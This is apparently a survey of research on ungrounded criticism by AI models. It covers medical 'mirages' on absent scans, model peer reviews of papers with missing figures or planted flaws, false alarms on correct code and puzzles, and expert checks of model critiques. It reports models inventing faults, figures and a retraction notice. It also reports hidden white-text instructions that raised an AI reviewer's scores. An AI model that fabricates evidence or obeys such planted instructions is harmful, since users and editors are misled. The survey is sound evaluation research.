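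Without the images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy across six benchmarks. Lucky guesses explain only part of this. They matter most on a radiology set with only yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get about half right. A small text-only model trained on questions about chest X-rays received no images, yet it beat both the leading models and the average radiologist on new questions from the same collection. It also wrote explanations that resembled the genuine ones.

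A correct verdict is poor evidence of grounding, because a model can reach the right diagnosis from the wording of the question and then justify it by describing a shadow on an X-ray it was never given. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image, a form of the evidence-removal test that a later section examines.

### Comments on missing figures in peer review

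Scientific papers often reach a model as text, without their figures. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, write 9,900 reviews of 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. The submission deadline came after both models' training data ended, so they couldn't have been trained on the papers. Some reviews were based on the text alone, and others on the text with figures. The review form had a field for comments on figures and tables, with an instruction to write "not assessable" if the figures were unavailable.

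Half of the text-only reviews described figures, even though the form offered a way to abstain. Some of these descriptions may have been grounded, because a paper's text usually discusses its figures. A model can correctly repeat a sentence such as "Figure 4 shows the loss decreasing" without receiving Figure 4. Alharbi doesn't separate such repetition from invention, or report how many of the descriptions were criticisms. The result shows that the models did not follow an instruction to abstain, but the share of reviews with invented visual details could be well below half.

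Alharbi also planted 145 flaws in 55 of the papers and checked that each was detectable from the paper itself. In one example, the abstract claims a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still give 2.25. The models found 12.1% of the flaws with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend.

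Supplying the figures made the models less likely to find the planted flaws and led them to give higher scores. They gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1, including those that human reviewers had clearly rejected with an average of 3.4. Alharbi then had Qwen act as editor and gave it the reviews and the full manuscript. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

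The same models commented on figures they hadn't been given, missed most of the contradictions in the supplied text, and gave generous scores. A reviewer that doesn't check the paper can both invent details and be too lenient. These two models were already old when the study appeared, and detection rates in particular may be much higher for current models.

### Do models notice that something is missing?

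Text-only tests give similar results. Part of *AbstentionBench* uses maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted, so the right response is to point out that information is missing. Two reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built on, and they often made up the missing information.

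When the researchers gave one of these models, s1, a larger allowance for reasoning, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning models can internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that smaller models carry a signal that the answer is lacking but often answer anyway. For this reason, *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores noticing a gap separately from abstaining. A model reviewing a paper might notice that Figure 2 is missing and still criticize its error bars.

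The findings on reasoning in *AbstentionBench* come mainly from two open models from early 2025, and its results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* gives the findings some more recent support. Every reasoning model in that study abstained less well than people did, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

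One possible cause is that models are rarely trained on questions with missing evidence. *AbstentionBench* followed a family of open models, Tülu 3, through the later stages of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question but got worse on those with missing context, dropping sharply in the first of these stages. The researchers suspect that the training examples included too few such questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary training data pair each question with the right image, so nothing teaches the model what to do without one.

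Different training reduces mirages, as that explanation would predict. The method in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* starts by contrasting correct images with incorrect ones. Across ten base models, it cut the rate of mirages on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right general kind, such as a real scan other than the one the question was about. The retrained models also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

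A good instruction may be enough to prevent unsupported claims in some settings. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested two models with reference material that covered only some parts of each question. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and a small Llama model did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material reduced this to zero for Claude and 6% for Llama. Claude still answered the parts that the material covered, while Llama wrongly held back on 7% of them.

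Asadi and colleagues found the opposite: telling models to rely on the evidence made matters worse. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the wording of the instruction probably matters too. "Base your statements on the visual evidence" assumes there is visual evidence, while a rule to stay within the supplied material still makes sense when the material doesn't cover a point or when there is none. Neither result is about criticism, so it is unclear whether a one-sentence instruction would help as much when a model must also fill in a review form that requires weaknesses.

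### Why some ungrounded judgements are harsh and others kind

Models don't always respond negatively when evidence is missing. LLM Review praised an empty paper, while Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed melanoma from a photograph it never received.

The wording of the request probably accounts for much of the difference. Li and colleagues asked whether a paper had a strong research background, which makes "yes" an easy answer. Asadi and colleagues asked for a final diagnosis, which is usually the name of a disease. When they asked GPT-5 to interpret an absent chest X-ray and say whether there were any abnormal findings, it wrote a full report and found none. Under LLM Review's standard prompt, the model must give reasons both to accept and to reject a paper, whatever the paper contains. But none of these studies varied the request while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is still a conjecture.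 A direct test would be to ask about the same absent scan twice, once for signs of disease and once for signs of health.

Expectation is another possible explanation. Doctors order brain MRIs because they suspect a problem, and medical texts discuss the scans that confirmed one. A model that fills in for a missing scan with what usually appears in such texts would therefore lean towards reporting disease. Abstracts of published papers often claim advances, so the same tendency would lead a model to credit a missing paper with "a novel methodology".

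Models also tend to give papers moderately favourable scores. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored papers from their abstracts, and 97% of its direct scores fell between 6 and 8, although the human scores varied widely. *MMReview* (2025) found that models, unlike human reviewers, gave higher scores to longer inputs, and Ye and colleagues saw a similar pattern. The low ratings for bare titles may therefore partly reflect how short a title is rather than any recognition that the paper is missing.

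When a model has the document, the text can influence its verdict. Ye and colleagues used tiny white type, which a person wouldn't see but a program would read, to hide instructions to praise the paper. LLM Review's average rating rose from 5.34 to 7.99. They also collected 500 papers that listed their own limitations, and the model-written reviews overlapped with those lists 4.5 times as much as human reviews did.

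Criticism copied from a paper's limitations section is grounded, but it adds little to what is already disclosed there. Removing only that section would test whether models' harsh judgements depend on it. If they do, the complaints should become more generic or more often invented. A drop in the number of complaints would suggest instead that models criticise only what they can find.

### Failed uploads and partial documents

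People ask models to review empty files without knowing it. A scanned PDF contains pictures of pages, so software that looks only for text extracts nothing from it. Ye and colleagues gave badly converted papers as one reason for their experiment. Asadi and colleagues point out that an image can also get lost when one program passes a task to another.

In these cases, the user may believe that the file arrived, and the software may register it as received. This makes "Number of attachments: 1" a fairer test than it seems. Asadi and colleagues chose the phrase to imitate the information that software sends with real images, and after a failed upload a model could receive only that information.

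Some developers already design their systems to avoid this problem. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system at a Japanese university hospital that gives the model page images when a PDF contains no text. The system also puts the full text of an attachment into the model's input. If the file is too long, it includes none of the text, and the model has to open the file with separate tools. The developers decided against automatically passing on selected extracts because the model might then answer as if it had read the whole document.

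The objection does limit what the numbers mean, because a mirage rate of 60% applies only when an image is missing, and none of these studies measured how often images go missing in ordinary use. If one upload in a thousand fails silently, a user will rarely encounter the problem, but a hospital that handles many thousands of scans will encounter it regularly.

Partial documents are harder to notice than empty ones because most of what the model reports about them is correct. Suppose a model receives the first 20 pages of a 30-page contract and criticizes the contract for having no termination clause. None of those 20 pages contains one, but the clause may be on page 27 (a later section includes a case of a truncated contract). A claim that something is absent is grounded only if the model has good reason to think it has the whole document. Software could supply that reason by giving the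 model the file's total page count and the number of pages sent.

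## Experiments on sound work: how often faults are invented

A model that has the whole document can still report a fault that isn't there. To measure how often this happens, researchers take work they know or presume to be good, give it to models and count the complaints. The share of works faulted ranges from about 1% in some experiments to nearly all in others. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers decided that the work was good and what they counted as a fault.

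### Published articles

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), four models reviewed 200 published articles, and 605 of the 800 reviews recommended major revision or rejection. Three of the models did so for nearly every article, one in all 200 of its reviews and the other two in 370 of their combined 400. The fourth did so for 17.5% of the articles. Detection rates for planted flaws ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

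An editor learns nothing from a reviewer that always recommends major revision, but the complaints behind that recommendation can still be true. The recommendation is a judgement about how much more work a paper needs. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, models attached a recommendation to 97–100% of the weaknesses they raised, while human reviewers did so for 69%. About 30% of the models' recommendations called for a new experiment, compared with 21% of the humans'. A model that asks for more work so readily can reach "major revision" without inventing any faults, so the 605 verdicts are evidence of harshness but don't establish how much of it was ungrounded.

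In a follow-up to the main study in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the full text of about 34,000 articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained "clear errors" in its research methods. He told the models to leave out anything they were unsure about. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for 99% of the articles and GPT-OSS 120B for 89%. DeepSeek R1 answered yes for 80% of the articles on which it gave a usable answer.

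Thelwall checked some of these claims by hand, for 30 articles. Some were wrong. Others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point or "increasing" where the authors meant "decreasing". These complaints are grounded, but they hardly justify answering yes to a question about clear errors in method. Only two claims looked plausible as serious errors, and both were too complex for him to settle. He describes the check as ad hoc and doesn't count the wrong claims separately from the trivial ones, so it gives no rate of invention.

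The same models almost never made a more specific accusation. When Thelwall asked whether the articles had been retracted, they wrongly answered yes 55 times and correctly answered no 48,977 times, so they don't simply agree with every negative suggestion. This may be because a retraction is a definite event, while a strict enough critic can call almost any limitation a "clear error".

### How much publication proves

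The models may have been right that the articles were bad, since peer reviewers miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 human reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

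The lack of a retraction is also weak evidence that a paper is sound. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that journals had retracted only about 20 in every 10,000 papers published in 2022, although many published findings do not replicate. It also reports that an AI agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. That figure doesn't establish how many of the papers were flawed, because the concerns came from a model and may be unfounded.

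Even so, flawed articles can explain only part of Thelwall's result. Suppose, pessimistically, that half of the articles contained a clear methodological error. Gemma reported one in 99% of articles, so at least 49% of all articles were sound but wrongly reported as flawed, a false alarm rate of at least 98% on the sound half. DeepSeek reported an error in 80% of articles, which gives a rate of at least 60% by the same calculation. For Gemma's false alarm rate to be as low as 50%, 98% of the articles would need to have a clear error.

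Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, checked the complaints instead of assuming that the papers were free of errors. They ran 12 reviewing systems on recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. A model first extracted the clear complaints from each review and set aside tentative or debatable ones. Python code then checked the complaints about numbers, and computer algebra checked those about mathematics. Panels of models with access to the paper or the cited works judged the rest. The checks classed each complaint as a real issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

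The false-positive rate was below 10% for most of the systems, and complaints about mathematics were the main source. This is encouraging because the papers were real and the systems included current models from several developers. However, the figure leaves out vague and hedged criticism. Models also did much of the checking, so a misunderstanding shared by the reviewer and the panel could be counted as a real issue. Zubeldia and colleagues checked the mathematics with a component of their own reviewing system, which was one of the twelve being tested, so an outside check of those complaints would be useful.

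### Programs and problems with a known answer

Programs and puzzles allow a cleaner test, because researchers can check answers without relying on anyone's opinion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives an example of an invented fault. One model wrote a Python program for a contest problem called "Two Teams", and the program passed all ten tests. A critic agreed that the program was correct, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, decided it was incorrect.

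The program keeps a list of links between neighbouring players and uses the number −1 to mean "no neighbour on this side". The line directly above the write lets the program proceed only if the number isn't −1. The judge nevertheless reported that when a player had no neighbour, the program would write to position −1 and corrupt the last entry, because position −1 of a Python list is its last element. Python programmers do make this subtle mistake, but the check makes it impossible here.

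This is a case of unused evidence, because the judge had the code. It then worked through one of the problem's examples and got 1121212 in one part of its answer and 1111122 in another. The program actually output 1121122, which was correct. A reader who knew Python but didn't look one line up might well have believed the explanation.

The study reports false objections as a share of all the critic's decisions, on both correct and faulty answers. The false alarm rate is the number of false objections divided by the number of correct answers. In each row of the table, the critic reviews an answer by another copy of the same model.

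| Critic and task | Correct answers it rejected | Faulty answers it accepted | Share of its objections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 1% | 22% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 3% | 51% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, programs | 4% | 53% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programs | 5% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 16% | 37% | 33% |

The puzzle figures rest on about 120 puzzles for each model, so 1% is a single rejected answer. The programming figures rest on almost a thousand problems each, so they are steadier. Each critic was more likely to accept a faulty answer than to reject a correct one. The last column shows the effect of base rates described earlier. Because most of the answers were correct, a false alarm rate of only 5% made about one objection in seven false.

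A judge working alone can do much worse. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself, and when it saw just a proposed answer, it rejected about a third of the correct ones. Judges in this position try to work out the puzzle's rule, sometimes get it wrong, and then mark the right answer as a mistake. When Opus 4.5 also saw a stronger model's opinion of the answer, it rejected only about 1% of the correct ones. The false criticism came from trying to check puzzles it couldn't solve, so a friendlier prompt would not fix it.

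### When the author believes the critic

A false criticism does more damage if somebody acts on it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution and explained why, and the solver could revise a rejected solution once.

On one problem, the solver correctly answered 17. Another copy of the same model reviewed the solution and objected that 17 sets of three points in a triangle wouldn't always give 17 different circles. It cited the nine-point circle, a real theorem that nine special points of a triangle lie on one circle. The solver accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7.

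Tanveer picked this example because it was clear, and it wasn't typical. The solver had 52 correct answers, and its copy rejected 18 of them (35%). The solver changed only three of those 18, all to wrong answers, and repeated its correct answer in the other 15 cases. The review also led to nine wrong answers being corrected, so the final score rose from 52 to 58, a gain too small to rule out chance. If the solver had changed all 18 to wrong answers, the score would have dropped to 43.

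A reviewer from a different family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only one of the 52 correct answers. It caught fewer of the wrong ones (27 of 48, compared with 41 for a copy of the solver), but the final score still rose to 64, and no correct answers were lost. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, rejected no correct answers but was useless as a reviewer because it rejected only two wrong ones.

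Two features of the set-up complicate the comparison. To save space, Tanveer showed reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of a solution, with a note that earlier steps had been omitted, so some objections to the reasoning may have concerned steps the reviewer couldn't see. Also, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews hit a usage limit and counted as acceptances, so a few false rejections may have gone uncounted, along with correct ones. The contrast between 18 and one is still large, but it doesn't show that reviewing one's own work causes false alarms, because the Qwen, Gemini and Claude critics in the table also reviewed their own model's answers and rejected far fewer correct ones.

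### How the request changes the criticism

The clearest evidence on wording comes from an experiment about memory. Many assistants now save notes about a user and load them into later conversations. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users told five Claude models about a setback caused by lax feedback, such as failing an exam after being reassured that their work was fine. The models wrote themselves a note, then gave feedback on 40 sound arguments in a new session with the note loaded.

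Without a note, none of the models asserted flaws in more than 4% of the arguments. With a note, the rate rose to 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 also asserted flaws much more often, though less often than the others. The arguments were the same in both cases, so the note caused the increase.

The users had complained about one bad experience and had not asked the models to find fault with every later argument. But about 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. The models also became stricter about other kinds of work. They marked down correct olympiad proofs, and the rate at which Opus 4.7 preferred the better of two poems fell from 55% to 24% when the better one was the user's.

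Notes that recorded a request for kindness had the opposite effect, though a smaller one. Opus 4.7 missed the error in 21.8% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 15.6%, and Fable 5 missed 24.2% of fallacious arguments, up from 18.7%. Sonnet 5 chose the user's poem, which was always the weaker one, in 84% of pairs, up from 52.5%.

The test used only forty arguments, and a model judged whether each reply asserted a flaw. The increase from 4% to around 60% is far too large for these limitations to explain.

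Without a note, critics invented very few faults in a short, sound argument. If they invented faults whenever real ones were scarce, they should have invented many here. This fits the theory that the demand for a fault leads critics to invent one, and it suggests that current models can recognise sound work when nothing pushes them to find something wrong. The note's effect also means that two people can send the same text and visible question to the same model and get opposite verdicts because of a note that one of them has forgotten.

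### Do simple instructions help?

To reduce false complaints, people often tell the model it is free to report no faults, require a quotation for every fault, or word the request neutrally. The evidence that these methods work is uneven.

Thelwall's prompt let the models answer no and asked them to describe errors only "if any", but they still reported errors in most articles. Guttenbeil found that permission to find nothing helped but did not solve the problem. Neither study compared the same works with and without this permission, so their results don't show how large its effect is. Thelwall's figures might have been even higher without it.

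Asking model reviewers to be more careful seems to do little. *BadScientist* (2025), which tested whether fabricated papers could fool such reviewers, concluded that it was not enough. Adding explicit integrity checks sometimes *increased* acceptance of the fabricated papers.

*Required quotations.* Thelwall also asked the models to copy out the passage containing each error, and the rates were still high. A model asked for a quotation may also invent it or get it wrong. In the retraction test, where the prompt asked for a copy of the retraction notice, one model supplied a complete notice for a mathematics article that had not been retracted. The notice alleged that the authors had copied text, equations and figures and had published inconsistent mathematics. In one of the puzzles from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic worked out the right rule but misquoted the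 answer it was checking, giving a 7 in place of a 6. The other model quoted the row correctly in reply, but the critic repeated its mistake.

It is still worth asking for a quotation, because software can search the document for it and discard the complaint if the quotation isn't there. This check would have caught both inventions, but not the Python judge's error, since the judge accurately quoted the line it criticized and ignored the one above. Some complaints also have no passage to quote because they concern something missing, such as a comparison group in the reading study.

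*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for code. A model that calls a program wrong must normally write a short script that generates an input that makes the program fail. If the model thinks the program is correct, it leaves the script empty. The grader runs the script, checks that the input follows the problem's rules, and feeds it to the program. Here, the judge that reported the indexing bug would have had to produce an input that triggered it.

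Asking a model only to imagine a failing input may have the opposite effect. The prompt behind the Python example told the judge to work through an example of its own, to treat the author's defence as biased, and to name a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. It also told the judge to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. After reading cases in which the judge overruled two models that were right, the researchers suspected that the prompt encouraged it to make up counterexamples.

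The researchers removed all four instructions and ran the judge again. When the judge saw only the author's side, its accuracy rose by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights correct and faulty programs equally. In full debates, where the indexing bug had appeared, accuracy rose by 0.014, which could be noise. A larger judge's accuracy barely changed. A judge from another family, gpt-oss-20b, did worse without the instructions, partly because more of its answers were unreadable. The experiment measured whether verdicts were right but didn't count invented faults, and it removed the four instructions together, so the effect of each is unknown. The results only weakly support the idea that asking for a counterexample produces false ones.

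Liang and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of neutral wording, since their two conditions differ only in the note. Their result implies that removing a demand for rigour can prevent many false complaints. It doesn't show whether rewording an ordinary request, say from "What are the weaknesses?" to "Assess this study", has a comparable effect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* offers some support for such an effect, since it reports that more detailed prompts could increase fault-finding in correct code.

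A test of any of these remedies needs works with planted flaws as well as sound ones. Otherwise, a prompt that made the model approve everything would look like a complete success. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) measured how many planted errors AI systems caught, but not their false positives. Of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, single systems caught between 30 and 71. All the systems' output combined caught 93, but it would also include every system's false complaints.

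### Too harsh or too lenient?

Other researchers worry that models are too kind. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports that models tend to accept authors' claims without checking them and can present weak manuscripts as credible. Alharbi's two models, described earlier, gave high scores even to rejected papers. By contrast, *LLM-REVal* (2025) describes papers that model reviewers systematically undervalued. Human reviewers had given these papers middling scores, and one was accepted at a major conference.

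The studies disagree partly because they tested different models, and models differ widely in how readily they find fault. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* gave four models the same articles, and the share of harsh verdicts ranged from 17.5% to 100%. In *BadScientist*, when the only task was to detect fabricated papers, OpenAI's o3 had a false-positive rate of 84%, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1.

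The effect of the prompt also depends on the model. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with a 978-line set of instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the long version raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection of planted errors from 12% to 37% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 37% to 53%. GPT-5.5's rate barely changed, going from 60.5% to 61.3%.

The false alarm rates above are lowest for puzzles and short arguments and highest for long articles. A forty-page article always contains something to object to, unlike a correct puzzle answer. Programs fall in between, perhaps because a critic following code by hand has many chances to make a mistake.

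Researchers also measure harshness using different parts of a review, such as the score, the recommendation or the list of complaints, and these can be inconsistent. The reviewers in *BadScientist* often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and then recommended accepting it. Such a review would count as lenient if judged only by its recommendation, but harsh if judged by the number of complaints.

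A model can also be too harsh and too lenient at once. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, rejected 16% of correct programs and accepted 37% of faulty ones. Making such a critic stricter can add false rejections without helping it catch more real faults. *FLAWS* (2025) describes OpenReviewer, a small model trained on human reviews to counter the excessive praise of general-purpose models and match people's more critical ratings. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, it found fewer than 3% of the planted errors, even in machine learning, the field it had trained on.

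## Experts checking criticisms against the work

Most work that people send for review has no answer key. Nobody can check a psychology paper by running tests, so an expert in the field has to read the paper and the criticism and decide whether the criticism is correct. This is slow, and experts often disagree. But it works on real criticism of real work, and researchers can check human reviewers' criticism the same way.

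### People and critics working together

OpenAI had people check model-written criticism early on because it hoped such criticism would help them grade its models' answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and larger models wrote more helpful ones.

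In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe CriticGPT, the code critic mentioned earlier. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

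The developers could choose how many invented bugs to accept. The system wrote many candidate critiques of each program and selected one using a quality score from another model plus an adjustable bonus for length. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more invented ones, so the detection rate r and the false alarm rate f in the earlier formula rose together.

Contractors working with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. This improvement depends on the person being able to tell a real bug from an invented one. A programmer can often do that by running the code, but the reader of a paper has no comparable test.

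### Bad sentences in human and model reviews

Model-written reviews contain more deficient sentences than human ones, but most of the difference doesn't come from invented claims. The evidence comes from ReviewCritique, a collection that Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*. Forty NLP researchers checked 380 human reviews of 100 conference papers, along with 60 reviews that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus wrote of 20 of those papers. They marked a sentence as deficient if it got the paper wrong, gave no constructive feedback, was too subjective, or named a fault without evidence. Those who checked the model reviews didn't know that models had written them.

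The experts marked 14.0% of the sentences in model reviews as deficient, compared with 6.3% in human reviews. The most common problem in the model reviews, accounting for 30.49% of the deficient sentences, was a demand for something outside the paper's scope, such as tests in languages other than English. Such a paper usually does test only English, but the experts objected to calling this a weakness. Many of these criticisms were therefore unfair even though the facts behind them were correct.

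Recalculating the results as rates per 1,000 sentences makes the two groups easier to compare.

| Problem | Human reviews | Model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for something outside the paper's scope | 3 | 42 |
| Misunderstands the paper | 14 | 14 |
| Overlooks something the paper states | 12 | 8 |
| Makes a statement that nothing in the paper supports | 0.2 | 11 |
| Shows a lack of field knowledge | 11 | 9 |
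| Contradicts another part of the same review | 0.4 | 12 |

The rows on misunderstanding, overlooking and unsupported statements come closest to ungrounded criticism. Together they account for about 27 sentences in every 1,000 by humans and 32 by models, a much smaller gap than the overall figures suggest. The errors differ in kind, though. Human reviewers more often missed something on the page, which Du and colleagues put down to impatience, while models more often asserted something that wasn't there. (The model figure for unsupported statements rests on only 17 sentences.)

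These rates cover whole reviews, including summaries and praise, so they aren't error rates for criticisms. Models may also have avoided some mistakes by saying little that was specific. Du and colleagues attribute the models' low rate of inexpert statements to this, since a remark that would suit most papers in the field seldom gets a technical detail wrong. *HalluPeer* and a similar collection, ReviewScore, which a later section covers, also count errors in human reviews.

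The same models did badly when Du and colleagues had them pick out deficient sentences in the human reviews. The experts agreed with only 14% to 19% of their choices, while random picks would have been right about 6% of the time. The experts therefore considered most of the faulted sentences acceptable, as one would expect when an error-prone critic judges mostly sound text.

### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

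The models in ReviewCritique are now several generations old. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check with newer models. In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' published human reviews and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which worked as agents that could open the supplementary files, read the authors' code and search the web.

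The scientists judged each criticism separately. They called it correct if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer stated it clearly. They rated the significance of each correct criticism, and if it had any, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Each scientist also named the best and worst human reviewer of the paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
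|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human in the last column is statistically significant, but the other two models' leads could be due to chance. About a fifth of the worst human reviewer's criticisms were wrong or unclear, and none of the models was reliably more correct than that reviewer.

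The comparison with the top-rated reviewer is a little unfair to the models. The scientists chose the best reviewer after rating that person's criticisms, so the selection itself partly explains the high score. An ordinary reviewer presumably scores somewhere between the best and the worst, as the models do. But the models may have benefited from being limited to five criticisms, while the average human review contained nearly nine. A reviewer who keeps only the five strongest points should make fewer poor ones. Kim and colleagues, however, think the limit put the models at a disadvantage.

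The scientists knew which criticisms came from models. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, so they disagreed about as often as they called a GPT-5.2 criticism incorrect. Averages over hundreds of criticisms can still be reliable with that much disagreement, but a single expert's verdict on a single criticism is far from conclusive.

Of the scientists' 260 optional comments on the models' weaknesses, 37 were about a model criticizing a paper for leaving out something it contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air quality in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution there. The bias is real, but the paper corrects for it in several lines and an equation. This is an example of unused evidence, and someone who knew about the bias but hadn't read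 the methods section would probably have believed the criticism.

Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the amount of material. When the paper, its supplements and its code don't all fit in the model's input, the agent summarises what it has read so far, and the summary loses details. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the errors should become rarer when the whole submission fits. The comments aren't enough to test this, because they record the mistake but not what was in the model's input at the time.

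They also say that humans don't share the models' recurring weaknesses. The scientists' comments are poor evidence for that, because they were about the models. In ReviewCritique, human reviewers overlooked statements in the paper under review at least as often as models did.

### Which claim does a criticism dispute?

A criticism is easier to check when it is clear which of the paper's claims it disputes. In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) linked criticisms to claims by hand for 60 human reviews of 41 papers rejected by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Annotators who work in the field marked every passage in a review that disputed something the paper claimed, leaving out complaints about unclear writing or missing related work. For each passage, they then chose the claims whose truth it directly disputed from a list GPT-4o had extracted from the paper. If the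 list had missed the right claim, they typed it in.

The annotators marked 168 passages and found a target for 120. They could not find a particular claim that the other 48, all from human reviewers, disputed. Ou and colleagues use "grounded" differently, to mean that a criticism targets a claim the paper makes. The false criticism "The study has no comparison group" would count as grounded under their definition because it targets the claim that the reading app works.

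The collection supports three tasks, and the researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1 on each. One task was to find the claims that a given criticism disputes. All four models agreed with the annotators less than the annotators agreed with one another, even though agreement among the annotators was modest.

In another task, models labelled a human reviewer's criticism by type, such as a complaint about novelty or insufficient evidence, and tried to rewrite it more precisely. They labelled about as well as people did. Their rewriting added little, and two human judges most often saw no difference in precision between the original and the rewrite. Sometimes a model removed the line number that readers needed to find the passage. The judges preferred o3-mini's version 30% of the time, but it changed the criticism's meaning in 17.5% of cases.

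The hardest task was to find the weakness in a claim without a reviewer's help. GPT-4o compared the weaknesses that the models found with the one the human reviewer had raised about the same claim, and judged 80% to 86% of them to be different. A different weakness isn't necessarily wrong. When Ou and colleagues read the answers, they found many that were too general and some that denied the paper had discussed the claim at all, but they don't give counts.

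Later evidence suggests that a criticism's absence from human reviews is a poor sign that a model made it up. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about a quarter of the models' criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper. The scientists rated 81.8% of these as correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that a human had also made, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even among human reviewers, only about a quarter of one reviewer's criticisms had a match in another's review.

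Agreement between two models is weak confirmation that a criticism is correct. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism of the same paper by another, and found that 21% of the pairs from two models made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. Models that tend to notice the same things may also misread the same things, so two chatbots could give a user the same mistaken complaint.

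The *CLAIMCHECK* annotators also rated how far they agreed with each criticism. In the pilot, where several people rated the same criticisms, agreement between annotators was below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Expert checking is more reliable for the narrower question in the larger study, where scientists mainly had to say whether a problem existed. The *CLAIMCHECK* annotators were judging whether criticisms were well founded, which mixes fact with opinion.

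### Criticism that barely changes with quality

Human reviewers wrote more criticism of weak papers than of good ones, but GPT-4o wrote hardly any more for the weak ones, according to *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025). Li, Xiao and colleagues compared human and model reviews of 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. They sorted the papers into good, borderline and weak using the human reviewers' scores, and used software to count the scientific terms, such as methods, tasks and metrics, in each part of a review.

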